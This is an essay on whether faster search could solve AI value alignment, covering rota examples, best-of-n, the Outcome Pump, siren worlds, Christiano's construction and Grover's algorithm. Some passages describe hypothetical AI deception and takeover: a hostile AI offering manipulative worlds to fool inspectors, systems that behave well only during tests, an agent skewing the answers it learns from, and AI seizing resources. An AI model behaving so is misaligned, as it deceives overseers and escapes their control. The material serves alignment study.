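# The value alignment problem and whether faster search could solve it

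## What value alignment asks for and what a search can supply

Value alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what people actually value. In 1960, before the problem had this name, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with, they should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) quote that warning in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* and ask what a machine should be aligned with. They report that AI researchers usually answer with a person's instructions, intentions or preferences.

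A hospital manager tells a computer to cut overtime costs when it draws up the nursing rota. A system aligned with her instructions cuts overtime, whatever else happens. One aligned with her intentions cuts it in the way she meant, presumably without exhausting the nurses, and one aligned with her preferences produces the rota she would choose over the others. But she may be misinformed, or unfair to the night staff, so Gabriel and Ghazavi treat alignment with values as a further, more demanding aim. They also note that most technical work deals with one person and one machine, while a ward, let alone a society, includes many people who reasonably disagree. Formal models mostly leave out such disagreement and represent people's true values as a function that scores every outcome.

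Computers are good at searching and keep getting faster, so some people hope that a powerful enough search could solve the value alignment problem. The usual reply is that a search needs a rule for scoring candidates, and we don't have one for human values. The strength of this reply depends on what is being searched for.

### The four parts of a search

A search, or optimisation, starts from a set of candidates that it could return. An objective gives each candidate a score. A procedure determines which candidates to examine and in what order. It might draw them at random, make small improvements to the best one so far, or use a more sophisticated method. A budget of time and hardware limits how many candidates the procedure can examine.

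Suppose the hospital's computer has six possible rotas and the objective is the lowest overtime cost.

| Rota | Overtime cost | Longest run of night shifts for one nurse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | £9,400 | 4 |
| B | £8,100 | 3 |
| C | £8,800 | 4 |
| D | £7,900 | 4 |
| E | £8,600 | 3 |
| F | £6,200 | 11 |

A slow computer has time to check only rotas A, B and C before the manager needs an answer, and it returns B. A faster computer with the same objective checks all six and returns F. F scores better than B on that objective, but it is a worse rota because a nurse has to work eleven nights in a row.

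Now the manager adds a rule that nobody may work more than four nights in a row. The slow computer still returns B, and the faster one returns D, which is cheaper and breaks no rule. Speed therefore helps once the objective is right, but it doesn't produce the rule. Comparing a billion more rotas wouldn't show whether eleven nights are tolerable, because that is a fact about nurses. Other records might contain it, such as complaints, resignations, and old rotas that the staff refused to work. A machine that inferred the rule from those records would be doing value learning, and its answer would depend on the records as well as on its speed.

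The set of candidates can also be wider than the designers suppose. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm was used to design an oscillating circuit. Soares writes that the algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator on an abstract model of the circuit board, but on real hardware it found a design that used the board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The designers had not considered radio reception, so their objective did not rule it out.

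### Measuring search power

Search power is the number of candidates that a search can in effect compare, conveniently measured in bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the same institute as Soares, described a general method for measuring it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks all possible outcomes, counts those that rank at least as high as the one the search achieved, and divides by the total. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done at least as well, and the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal is the search power in bits. Picking the best of 1,024 equally likely candidates therefore takes 10 bits, since 2 to the tenth power is 1,024.

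The first step is to rank the options, and the number of bits has no meaning without that ranking. Rota F is the best of six by cost, so it scores about 2.6 bits. If the same six rotas are ranked by how well they let nurses rest, F comes last and scores 0 bits.

Commenters under Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure leaves out how many trials the search made. One of them later suggested separating power, which shows in the result, from effort, which is the work done to get it. A faster machine allows more effort in the same time, but how much power that adds depends on the search procedure. With blind drawing, each doubling of the number of draws adds roughly one bit, so a machine a thousand times faster gains only about 10 bits. A better procedure can gain far more on the same hardware.

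AI developers nevertheless use blind drawing, in a method called best-of-n. As OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes it, the developer draws n answers from a language model, scores each one, and keeps the answer with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer, so it is a proxy, or stand-in, for an objective that is impractical to measure directly. Extra search can help even when the objective is imperfect. With WebGPT, an OpenAI system of the GPT-3 era that browsed the web to answer questions, taking the best of 64 answers beat a version trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and even taking the best of four significantly increased human preference for the answers.

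Researchers measure how much selection best-of-n applies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which captures how far the distribution of winning answers is from the distribution of ordinary ones. A common formula puts it at log(n) − (n − 1)/n, with a natural logarithm. For n = 1,024 that gives about 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits. This is less than the 10 bits needed to always pick from the top 1,024th of the distribution, because 1,024 random draws miss that top slice about 37% of the time and the winner then comes from further down. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is an upper bound, so the true figure can be lower. The number of draws needed grows quickly with the amount of selection, and OpenAI puts it at around 60,000 per answer for 10 nats, a little over 14 bits.

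### Three things a search might look for

People who expect search to help with alignment can mean quite different things by it.

One is plan search, in which the candidates are actions or outcomes. The case for it is that human planners are limited by what they can think of, so a machine that compares far more plans should find some that nearly everyone would be glad of. Perhaps a simple objective is enough if it points in roughly the right direction. Soares agrees that a superintelligent machine would be useful because it could find plans that its programmers never imagined. He names two researchers who proposed simple objectives for such a machine. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that a system should seek out observations with new regularities that it can quickly learn to compress, which he hoped would yield curiosity and a taste for beauty. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2001 training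 a simple system to recognise happy faces and voices, and then having a more intelligent one act to produce many of them. Each supplied an objective and left the rest to intelligence, so neither thought that speed alone was enough. Soares argues that a strong search would satisfy both objectives in ways their proposers did not want, and he notes that Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw in his.

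Another is value-model search, in which the candidates are models of what people value and the objective is fit to data about people. The usual reply works much less well here, because a measure of fit can be specified without specifying human values. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Gabriel and Ghazavi describe, is an early form of this search. The system observes behaviour, assumes that the behaviour is good at achieving something, and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Soares is not an optimist, but he grants that an intelligent system with a refined enough model of humans might already hold the data needed to work out what they care about, "given that the right question is asked".

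In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues make the strongest recent case that faster search could help. They propose a "Scientist AI", a system that builds theories to explain its observations and answers questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. Its training objective would have a single best solution. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution, making it both more accurate and safer. This is a design goal, not a measured result, and the paper argues for its research plan in words, without equations. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that the system would end up with a formula for right and wrong. They write that it appears impossible to state that difference formally without listing every case. They want the Scientist AI to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and to include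 its uncertainty about human intentions in that estimate.

An obvious difficulty with fit as an objective is that the data record what people do and say. Gabriel and Ghazavi discuss the Moral Machine experiment, which collected the intuitions of millions of people about whom a self-driving car should spare. Respondents tended to favour saving more lives over fewer. In poorer countries they also tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status people. A model that fitted these answers perfectly would reproduce both tendencies, but most people would want only the first in a machine. Gabriel and Ghazavi attribute to Derek Parfit and Peter Singer the hope that moral insight might grow out of a general capacity to reason. They contrast this with Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. If Parfit and Singer are right, a powerful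 reasoner could correct for the flaws in its data, but relying on that would be risky.

The last is design search, whose candidates are AI systems or methods of training them. It is appealing because people can often recognise a good solution they could not have devised. If a fast search, perhaps one run by AI researchers working on alignment, produced thousands of training methods, humans would only have to pick out one that works. Bengio and colleagues suggest something similar, which is to use a Scientist AI as a research tool for building smarter systems more safely. They consider this job particularly dangerous to give to AI agents with goals of their own. Design search also needs an objective, which here is a test that can distinguish an aligned system from one that only looks aligned.

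### "More computing power helps not at all on FAI"

The flattest denial that speed helps is a remark in brackets by Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*: "More computing power helps not at all on FAI." FAI stands for "Friendly AI", his term for an aligned system of great power. (The essay's title names his proposal for what such a system should do, which is roughly what humankind would want if it knew more and thought faster.)

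The remark closes a list of ways to wipe out the human species, a problem Yudkowsky presents as easier than Friendly AI. One way is brute force. As computers improve, "blind probers" who try out AI designs without understanding them need less technical brilliance to find one that can improve itself. Yudkowsky doesn't spell out why the same probing would fail to find a Friendly AI, but the surrounding text suggests a reason. A prober can tell whether a design is capable by whether it does impressive things. Friendliness, in his account, requires a goal that stays fixed while the system rewrites itself, and designers who understand that goal well enough to know it does what they think it does. His example is an AI trained to make humans smile, which might later fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A prober who tested that system while it was still weak would see smiling people and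 keep the design.

So blind probing has a workable objective for capability but not for friendliness, and a bigger budget speeds up only the search for capability. Bostrom reached a similar view in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he argued that more hardware lets people build machine intelligence with less understanding and makes brute-force methods more likely, and that both probably increase the danger.

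This is a reasonable argument against design search by people who don't understand what they find. But it doesn't justify "not at all", because it hardly applies to value-model search. Yudkowsky's own proposal relies on something similar. His Friendly AI would use detailed knowledge of a person's mind to work out what that person would want after thinking faster, which he stretches to include thinking with more computing power. Once somebody had defined the procedure for extrapolating, carrying it out would take plenty of computation. The essay also came many years before large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Finding out whether larger models learn more about human values would require measurement.

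### Stating an objective and getting a system to adopt it

Yudkowsky also writes in the same essay that, without a technical solution, what the designer of a superintelligence wants will have no effect on the outcome. Deciding what a system should pursue and getting it to pursue that are separate tasks, and a project can fail at either.

Bengio and colleagues call the first failure goal misspecification, in which the stated goal can be read in ways its writers did not intend, as "lowest overtime cost" could. They call the second failure goal misgeneralization, in which the stated goal may be perfect, but the system learns a different one that produces the same behaviour throughout training and testing, and the difference appears only later. They compare this to training a bear cub with fish. The cub does its tricks for years, then grows into a grizzly that can take the fish out of the trainer's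 hand.

Greater intelligence doesn't obviously close this gap. Soares observes that humans know what natural selection "intended" sex for, and still use contraceptives without feeling they've made a mistake. A system could likewise understand human intentions very well and pursue other goals.

Plan search has trouble with specification, since a computer that fully adopts the hospital's cost objective still returns rota F. Value-model search could solve specification without solving adoption, because a system could contain an accurate account of human values and still act on other grounds. Soares thinks the difficulty would lie in designing the system to use what it knows in exactly the right way. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the problem by building a system with no goals, which would estimate the harm in other AI systems' proposed actions and block those that are too risky. Design search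 relies on a test to catch failures of both specification and adoption. Each candidate is a whole system, and a test of behaviour gives the same score to one that has adopted the intended objective and to one that behaves well only during the test. A bigger budget supplies more candidates of both kinds but no way to tell them apart.

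## Thought experiments about unlimited search

Many early arguments about search and human values involve an imaginary machine that can search with no practical limit on time or hardware. The author gives it an objective and works out what it would return. If the result is still bad, slow hardware can't be the reason.

### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines the Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If you choose heads and toss a coin, you will see heads, because time resets whenever the coin lands tails. The device has no mind, so it can't understand English or guess what its owner wants. It also can't break the laws of physics, and if the owner asks for something too improbable, the time machine fails.

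The owner can also express degrees of preference by giving each outcome its own probability of a reset. In Yudkowsky's example, a 99% chance of a reset for heads and a 1% chance for tails shifts the odds from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, each outcome's new probability is its ordinary probability multiplied by its chance of escaping a reset, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to one. Yudkowsky calls the assignment of reset probabilities the future function, and it serves as the objective.

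The owner's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and he uses a wheelchair and can't go in after her. He holds up a photograph of her head and shoulders. The pump's scanners match it to her and identify the rest of her body as the object attached to the head. He then sets the future function so that the chance of a reset falls as she gets further from the centre of the building. He presses Enter. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her shattered body high into the air, away from the building's former centre.

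The pump has a safeguard, an Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the owner presses it. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam kills him. The button was supposed to register that he was unhappy, but the safeguard only disfavours futures in which somebody presses it, so it has no effect if he dies first.

Suppose the owner could try again, this time forbidding futures in which the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume. His mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He could forbid that too, and Yudkowsky parodies the resulting wish, with clauses against crumbling the walls and against waiting for the fire to burn out before somebody removes the body. Yudkowsky compares this to teaching a computer arithmetic by entering one sum after another. The owner rejects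 the explosion because he can see that it would kill his mother and he wants her to live, not because he has a stored rule against blowing up buildings that contain her.

The owner also cares about more than whether she lives. He would rather she came out unburned, and he would rather a firefighter led her out than a giant purple monster, though he would prefer the monster to the fire. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her but not the death of another person, and he may not know whether he would accept the death of a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He grants that this morality has a finite Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all the owner's judgements, but that program could still be very long.

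How much of this follows depends on how strongly the pump favours distance, which the story leaves open. Suppose that without the pump, a firefighter has a 1% chance of carrying the mother 50 metres from the centre, and an explosion has a one-in-a-million chance of throwing her 200 metres. If the chance of escaping a reset is proportional to distance, the explosion gets four times the weight of the rescue, and the rescue is still 2,500 times as likely. If the chance instead grows tenfold with every 25 metres, the explosion gets a million times the weight and becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue. So a weaker pump with the same crude objective could well have saved her. Yudkowsky clearly has a strong one in mind, since he wants outcomes near the top of the future function, and he puts genies that aren't very powerful in a separate class.

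The story also shows that a few short wishes fail, but not that every short wish must. Yudkowsky makes the general claim plausible by explaining that the wish looked safe because its author considered only the kinds of rescue he might have attempted himself. He gives a real example from biology, where some early biologists expected that selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters enforced such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. This is decent evidence that people overlook solutions they find repellent, though it doesn't show how long a safe wish would have to be.

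How long a wish must be also depends on who receives it. "I wish for you to do what I should wish for" is short, and Yudkowsky accepts that it would be safe with a genie that already shared all the speaker's standards. The complexity is then in the genie's standards instead of the wording of the wish. In a May 2024 note, he says the essay is about how much a superintelligence would need to value, not what it could understand or predict. This distinction has become important in arguments about language models.

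### Siren worlds

The pump's owner didn't see the outcome until it happened. Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) argues that letting people look at a future before they choose it, which would seem safer, also goes wrong if the search is strong enough.

Armstrong begins with a superintelligent AI that is secretly hostile to people. Its keepers let it only design future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. People inspect a design, and if they approve, the plan works exactly as described. The AI has to carry out these steps honestly, so it can choose only which worlds to offer. Armstrong expects it to offer a "siren world", which looks irresistible but conceals terrible suffering. He describes one that he thinks might fool him. It looks wrong and rather frightening at first, but the longer he studies it, the better he seems to understand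 his own values, and each doubt turns into a new insight.

The AI can do this because a whole universe is far more complicated than anyone's method of inspecting it. Armstrong uses "inspection criteria" to mean everything the inspectors rely on, including their values, their summary statistics and any clever schemes for finding out what is really happening. A design has to satisfy those criteria, but the AI can put anything in the parts they don't cover.

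Armstrong then removes the AI from the scenario. If siren worlds are possible, an exhaustive search through possible futures would find them even if no one had built them. He sees some force in the argument that good worlds would still score higher, since hiding misery takes extra machinery and being happy doesn't, but he thinks a "marketing world" would beat both. Everything in such a world serves to impress the inspectors, which leaves little room for anything else, though it need not hide any particular evil. He asks the reader to imagine two superintelligences competing for a high score on a scale that a human observer will apply. The one with puppets that it can make do anything or appear to feel anything should easily beat the one with a population of happy, independent people whom it doesn't coerce.

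Each extra check becomes another condition the search has to satisfy. If the inspectors read a summary, then run an automated test, then have a person take a brief look, the search will select a world that is unusually good at passing all three checks.

Armstrong recommends searching less hard and settling for a world that is good enough, which is called satisficing. Suppose that a trillion candidate worlds include a million that the inspectors would accept, and that all of these are good except for ten marketing worlds, which have the highest scores. A search for the top score always returns a marketing world, while a random choice from the accepted million returns one only once in 100,000 tries. A reader called Lumifer suggested another way to satisfice, by going through the worlds in turn and stopping at the first acceptable one.

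Armstrong also considers limiting the number of candidates. He thinks a thousand random worlds are very unlikely to include a marketing world, but also very unlikely to include a good one. Finding good ones would probably take at least a trillion candidates, which is about 40 bits of search power rather than 10. He prefers to choose the candidates better. If humanity faced 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as which of 25 very different AIs to switch on, there would be 2^25 possible futures, or about 33.6 million. He expects an acceptable one among them because they follow from choices that people already consider important. He adds that this would work only if none of the 25 AIs is trying to win the inspectors' approval.

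All these figures, including Armstrong's, are guesses, and he cannot say how many bits of search it would take before marketing worlds started to win. His remedies also assume that most worlds that pass inspection are good. If inspectors are easy to fool at the pass mark, choosing at random among the worlds they passed would give little protection. The argument still weakens the hope for plan search without exact figures, because it shows how more search can make the outcome worse even when a human judges every candidate. Later theorems about maximising a proxy give precise conditions for this kind of failure.

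One of Armstrong's readers objected that nobody can simulate whole universes, so nobody will ever be fooled by one. Someone replied in the thread that people might well ask an AI to simulate the consequences of a choice, glance at the result and approve it. The same reader asked why someone with a trustworthy question-answering machine wouldn't tell it to learn the idea of the good from a large collection of cultural works and then explain what it had learned. The machine would then search for a model of values instead of a plan, so the inspectors would not have to resist a persuasive case for a plan.

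Learning values from people wouldn't always prevent manipulation. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that a capable agent that learns values by asking people could influence their answers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or phrase the question in a leading or ambiguous way. Armstrong's example is the trolley problem, in which people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally very similar. An agent that decides which case to present has some control over what it learns. This worry applies to systems that gather their own data and benefit from particular answers. A model fitted to a fixed set of records has much less opportunity to influence what it learns.

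### Could anyone write the program?

Researchers also use unlimited computing to test whether they understand a problem. In what they call unbounded analysis, they ask whether anyone could write a program that would solve the problem on an impossibly large computer. Some versions need more than a larger computer. *Hypercomputer*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment, describes an imaginary machine that answers questions no finite computer could settle in general, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Nobody expects to find such a machine, but researchers can use the idea to ask what would happen if somebody ran a program that no real computer could run.

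Chess shows why it matters to know which program to run. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, an automaton that appeared to play chess. He argued correctly that it contained a human operator, but he also argued that no machine could ever play the game. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from the last, and the opponent is free to choose any move. Even with an unlimited supply of gears, Poe would not have known how to arrange them to play chess.

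In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfect chess. The program lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. This tree is finite because a game is drawn if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backwards from the ends of the tree. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The full tree is far too big for any real computer, so Shannon also considered programs that search a limited distance ahead and score the positions they reach, for example by counting pieces. It took another 47 years and several more ideas before IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Faster hardware helped by letting programs search further ahead, but it would have contributed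 nothing without the idea of a search tree.

Alignment resembles chess before Shannon in that nobody has written a program that would reliably do what people value, even with unlimited computing power. Poe could look up the objective of chess in the rules, but he had no procedure for finding the moves. For alignment, the procedure is better understood. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, for example, is a complete mathematical description of an agent that would maximise its expected reward if it had unlimited computing power. However, the reward has to come from outside the description, and there is no rulebook that defines human values as the rules of chess define winning.

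A formula can easily hide this gap. Someone can write U for how good an outcome is for people and pass U to a search, and the design will seem complete even though it doesn't specify how to compute U. Trying to write the program exposes the problem before anyone has spent money on hardware.

One weakness of this method is that nobody can run these programs, so some mistakes that a first run would reveal go unnoticed. Another is that a failure to write one reflects the current state of knowledge and does not prove that writing one is impossible. Poe wrongly thought his conclusion was "susceptible of a mathematical demonstration".

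### What stays hard when computing is free

In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, John Wentworth (2020) uses the same idea to decide which parts of alignment deserve attention. Someone planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles doesn't start with the petrol stations, because there are plenty of them, but in an electric car the charging stations might determine the route. Computing power and data are both growing fast, so Wentworth treats them like petrol stations and asks what would still be difficult if both were unlimited.

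With unlimited amounts of both, he says, we basically know how to make the best possible predictions from a given set of data. One way is to update a detailed physical model of the world by Bayes' rule. Another is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data, gives more weight to shorter ones, and predicts accordingly. Any part of alignment that better prediction would solve therefore counts as easy.

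Even perfect prediction would leave much of the problem unsolved. A hospital manager who could forecast exactly which complaints each rota would cause would still have to decide whether complaints are the right thing to minimise, since the ward with the fewest might be one where the nurses are afraid to speak. Wentworth sees the same difficulty in ordinary machine learning, where clients rarely bring a problem that needs only prediction, along with the right data. The hard part is turning what they want into a prediction problem and then collecting the data for it.

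A commenter, John Maxwell, pointed out that some failures appear only in the unlimited case. For example, people have worried that the weighting of programs in Solomonoff induction could be "malign", but nobody has seen that problem in existing algorithms. Such a failure may not be evidence about how hard the real problem is. Wentworth agreed that his post should have made more of this. Removing the limits on computing can't make a problem harder, because any solution that works within the limits also works without them. Researchers can use Solomonoff induction in the unlimited setting, but they don't have to, and if another method avoids the failure, then the failure was specific to Solomonoff induction. A problem is "a good hard-problem candidate" when nobody knows how to solve it even with unlimited data and computing.

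On this argument, specifying human values may be a problem that faster hardware would not solve. The argument would lose its force if someone produced a program that specified them using unlimited computing power, even if nobody could ever run it. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, thought such programs were worth looking for because they are often easier to find than efficient ones and can serve as a starting point for finite approximations.

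### Extrapolating what people would want

One good reply to the Outcome Pump is to use computing power to work out the values before acting on them. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is an early attempt at this. He introduces it with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew the facts.

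The extrapolated Fred knows more, thinks faster, has become more like the person he wishes he were, and has developed in the company of other people. Yudkowsky uses "the dynamic" to mean the program that would work out what this Fred wants. Philosophers have often defined a person's good similarly, by what that person would want with full information. Rosati (1995) finds the first clear statement of the idea in Henry Sidgwick and discusses related accounts by John Rawls and Richard Brandt. In Yudkowsky's version, a machine does the calculation, and it covers everybody.

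Fred's volition may not be clear. Yudkowsky says it has "spread" if it is unpredictable and "muddle" if it contradicts itself, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the Fred of today. When the dynamic combines the volitions of all humankind, it looks for wishes that agree, but it doesn't take a majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. If there is too much chaos for a reliable answer, the young system should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

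A faster computer could carry out such an extrapolation sooner, but Yudkowsky also writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". Somebody has to supply a first dynamic that is precise enough to build and good enough to answer extremely complex questions. It can be imperfect, because it can later replace itself with whatever people would have preferred, but it has to be about what people want. Yudkowsky notes that one could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a program that imagines Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of his leaves. A faster computer would only run that program faster. Yudkowsky describes what the right dynamic should achieve, but he gives no account of how it would work beyond saying that the AI does "something complicated".

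### Christiano's construction

Eight years later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to define such a procedure mathematically in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). The term "indirect normativity" comes from Bostrom and means specifying values by describing a process that would arrive at them, without listing them. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version, in which the utility of a world is how good a person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano discussed his formalization with readers under the post *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*.

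The construction starts with recordings of a person's brain. The next step is a brute-force search, through every program that might model that brain, for one that explains the recordings. This program is called H. The construction also uses an ideal computer, T, with unlimited time and memory. T can be defined mathematically as a Turing machine, or by a formal specification of the Python programming language with no limit on memory.

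Christiano then connects H to T and lets the simulated person use the computer for as long as she likes. He expects that she would soon make herself an extremely pleasant place to work. She might also create colleagues, such as copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Together they would try to figure out what should be done. The process finally outputs a number, U, and the real AI's objective is to make U as large as possible.

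Although the calculation is fixed, its result depends on what kind of AI there is in the real world. The simulated people have unlimited computing power, so they can simulate the AI, watch how it reasons and what it does, and give a high number if they approve. An AI that is trying to increase the result and understands this has a reason to behave in a way that they would reward.

The brute-force search for H and the ages of reflection exist only in the definition of U. Nobody has to run them, and the AI only has to reason about how they would turn out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and hopeless to compute exactly, but which mathematicians can estimate very closely. Similarly, the AI might conclude that torturing people would lower U without working out what anybody would think after a thousand years.

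This is a serious proposal for solving alignment through search, because a search does supply part of the objective. Like value-model search, the search for H scores its candidates by their fit to data. If the rest of the proposal worked, more computing power would help in practice too, since an AI that reasoned better about U would act more as the simulated people wished. But Christiano wrote that he didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution, and he told his readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. He claimed that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that didn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, and that its precision would let people state their objections concretely.

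### Objections to the construction

Christiano had already noticed a difficulty with finding the person. Many programs would reproduce the same recordings, so the search needs a way to choose among them, and a natural choice is the shortest. But Christiano (2011) observes in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of human behaviour may consist essentially of that description. A program that simulates all of physics and then points to the place where the scanner was could be shorter than one that describes a particular brain connection by connection. The search would then have found a universe containing the person rather than a model of her alone. It isn't clear how to connect this simulated universe to T, because it already determines everything she will ever see. More computing wouldn't fix this, since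 the definition already allows an exhaustive search. A fix would require a better rule for what counts as a model of one person.

Even if the search does isolate her, she could still make mistakes. One of Christiano's readers compared her situation to being kidnapped and shut in a box for life with a moral question to answer. After ten years she might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that unlimited computing power would let her live much better than that. The reader then raised the opposite worry, that someone who can have anything might sink into artificial pleasures and put off the question for ever. The surroundings she chose could also change her character, so that small early decisions led to very different values. Another reader thought it far too hard for one person to organise a society of simulated minds while keeping their values, and her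 own, from drifting.

She could even freeze the computer by accidentally running a program that never stops. Christiano said a time limit of, say, a million years would be easy to add, but he ultimately wanted her to be able to run calculations of any length, which rules out a fixed limit. A reader suggested giving T the power to tell whether a program will stop, which would make it a hypercomputer. If she uses T to search possible futures for the best one, she is doing the kind of search that prompted Armstrong's warning about siren worlds.

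Some objections apply even if the simulated person makes no mistakes. Christiano noted that she would soon realise she was in a hypothetical situation, and he thought that in her place he would change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If human values are partly selfish, the simulated people might tell the AI to look after them instead of us. People also may not want to reflect at all. In *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a discussion of a different design, a commenter says that Christiano's has the advantage of assuming less about metaethics, but worries that many people are caught up in status games that make them want to freeze their moral views. Such people might reflect very little even if they had a thousand years to do it.

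Another objection is that the AI might be unable to reason about U, however sensible the definition. One commenter proposed replacing the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash of them, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse in practice, and adding a step to the definition of H that recovers the recordings by brute force. The definition has unlimited computing, so U is unchanged. People who know where the code came from still know that torture would probably lower U, but an AI that has only the formal definition can't infer this unless it breaks the code. So we can't assume that the AI can follow every line of reasoning that we can.

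The reply was that the AI could borrow the models that humans have of one another, or just ask. The commenter doubted that it could do either before it had a usable model of a human. With unscrambled recordings, a more powerful AI would presumably build that model sooner, so speed would help with this difficulty. What the AI did in the meantime might also matter, since even an AI with no idea what U rewards can see that resources are likely to be useful. Some readers feared that it would seize them destructively before it learned better. Another thought that an AI clever enough to take over the world for the sake of U would also be clever enough to realise that it should do so without destroying anything.

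*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* makes a more basic objection, that Christiano formalised a safe way of handing the problem to simulated people but left out how the extrapolation itself works. This is accurate, but he left it out deliberately. With a catastrophe threatening, he thought it better to concentrate on avoiding death and leave as much of the philosophy as possible to someone with more time. His approach therefore depends entirely on the judgement that a particular person in a particular situation would do well. People have to make that judgement themselves before they hand over the objective.

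Another objection concerns the universal prior, which weights programs by simplicity in Solomonoff induction. A program L bits long gets a weight of roughly 2^−L, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and some of those universes might contain intelligent beings. Suppose these beings work out that an AI somewhere is using the universal prior to make an important decision. They could arrange for their universe to produce data that matches everything the AI has seen so far and then departs from the truth in a way that suits them. If their programs were short enough, they would control the AI's predictions. The same could happen in the search for H. Christiano's 2011 note includes the related case of a person simulated by an agent with far greater resources.

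Outsiders might also threaten the AI. In *An argument against indirect normativity*, a commenter accepts that a remote agent could use blackmail to take control of an AI whose designers hadn't prepared for this, but says the same is true of many other AIs, whether or not their values come from a simulated person.

Maxwell asked whether the trouble with the universal prior would arise in any algorithm with enough computing power or is a quirk of this one. If it is a quirk, designers can use a different weighting, and by Wentworth's standard the problem is easy. The story about simulated beings can't settle this. It describes a possible failure, which is a good reason not to call the specification safe, but it gives no estimate of how many such beings there are or how short their programs would be. Nobody can find out by experiment, because no finite computer can calculate the universal prior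 exactly. Armstrong's marketing worlds and the exploding building have the same limitation. Either one refutes the claim that enough search will make up for a poor objective, but estimating how often a real system would fail, or after how much search, requires theorems with stated assumptions and measurements on systems that people can run.

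## What quantum computing and other speed-ups would change

Quantum computers are a more realistic prospect than a machine with no limits. Mathematicians have proved how much faster a quantum computer would be at one very general kind of search.

### How Grover's algorithm works

Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, imagines a phone directory that lists N names in random order. Someone looking for one entry has to check about N/2 names on average. Grover's algorithm takes roughly √N steps without sorting the directory first, but it needs a function that returns 1 for the wanted entry and 0 for every other.

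A quantum computer can hold all N candidates at once, in a superposition. Each candidate has an amplitude, a number that can be negative. Reading the memory reveals only one candidate, and the chance of seeing a particular one is the square of its amplitude. If all the amplitudes are equal, reading the memory is no better than picking at random, so the algorithm first has to raise the amplitude of the wanted candidate. To do this, it repeatedly flips the sign of the amplitude wherever C gives 1, then replaces every amplitude with twice the average minus its old value.

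Suppose there are four rotas and C marks only the third. Each amplitude starts at 0.5, which gives each rota a 25% chance. The flip changes the third amplitude to −0.5, so the average becomes 0.25. The second operation then changes the amplitudes to 0 for each unmarked rota and 1 for the third. One call to C therefore finds the third rota with certainty, whereas an ordinary search might need three calls. Another round would return the third rota's chance to 25%, so the algorithm has to stop at the right time.

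When the number of candidates, N, is large, each early round adds about 2/√N to the marked candidate's amplitude. The best time to stop is after about (π/4)√N calls, according to Zalka in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*. For 2^80 candidates, that is a little under 2^40 calls. At a billion calls a second, an ordinary search would take about 19 million years on average, and the quantum search would take about 15 minutes.

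### Why a quantum search can't do better

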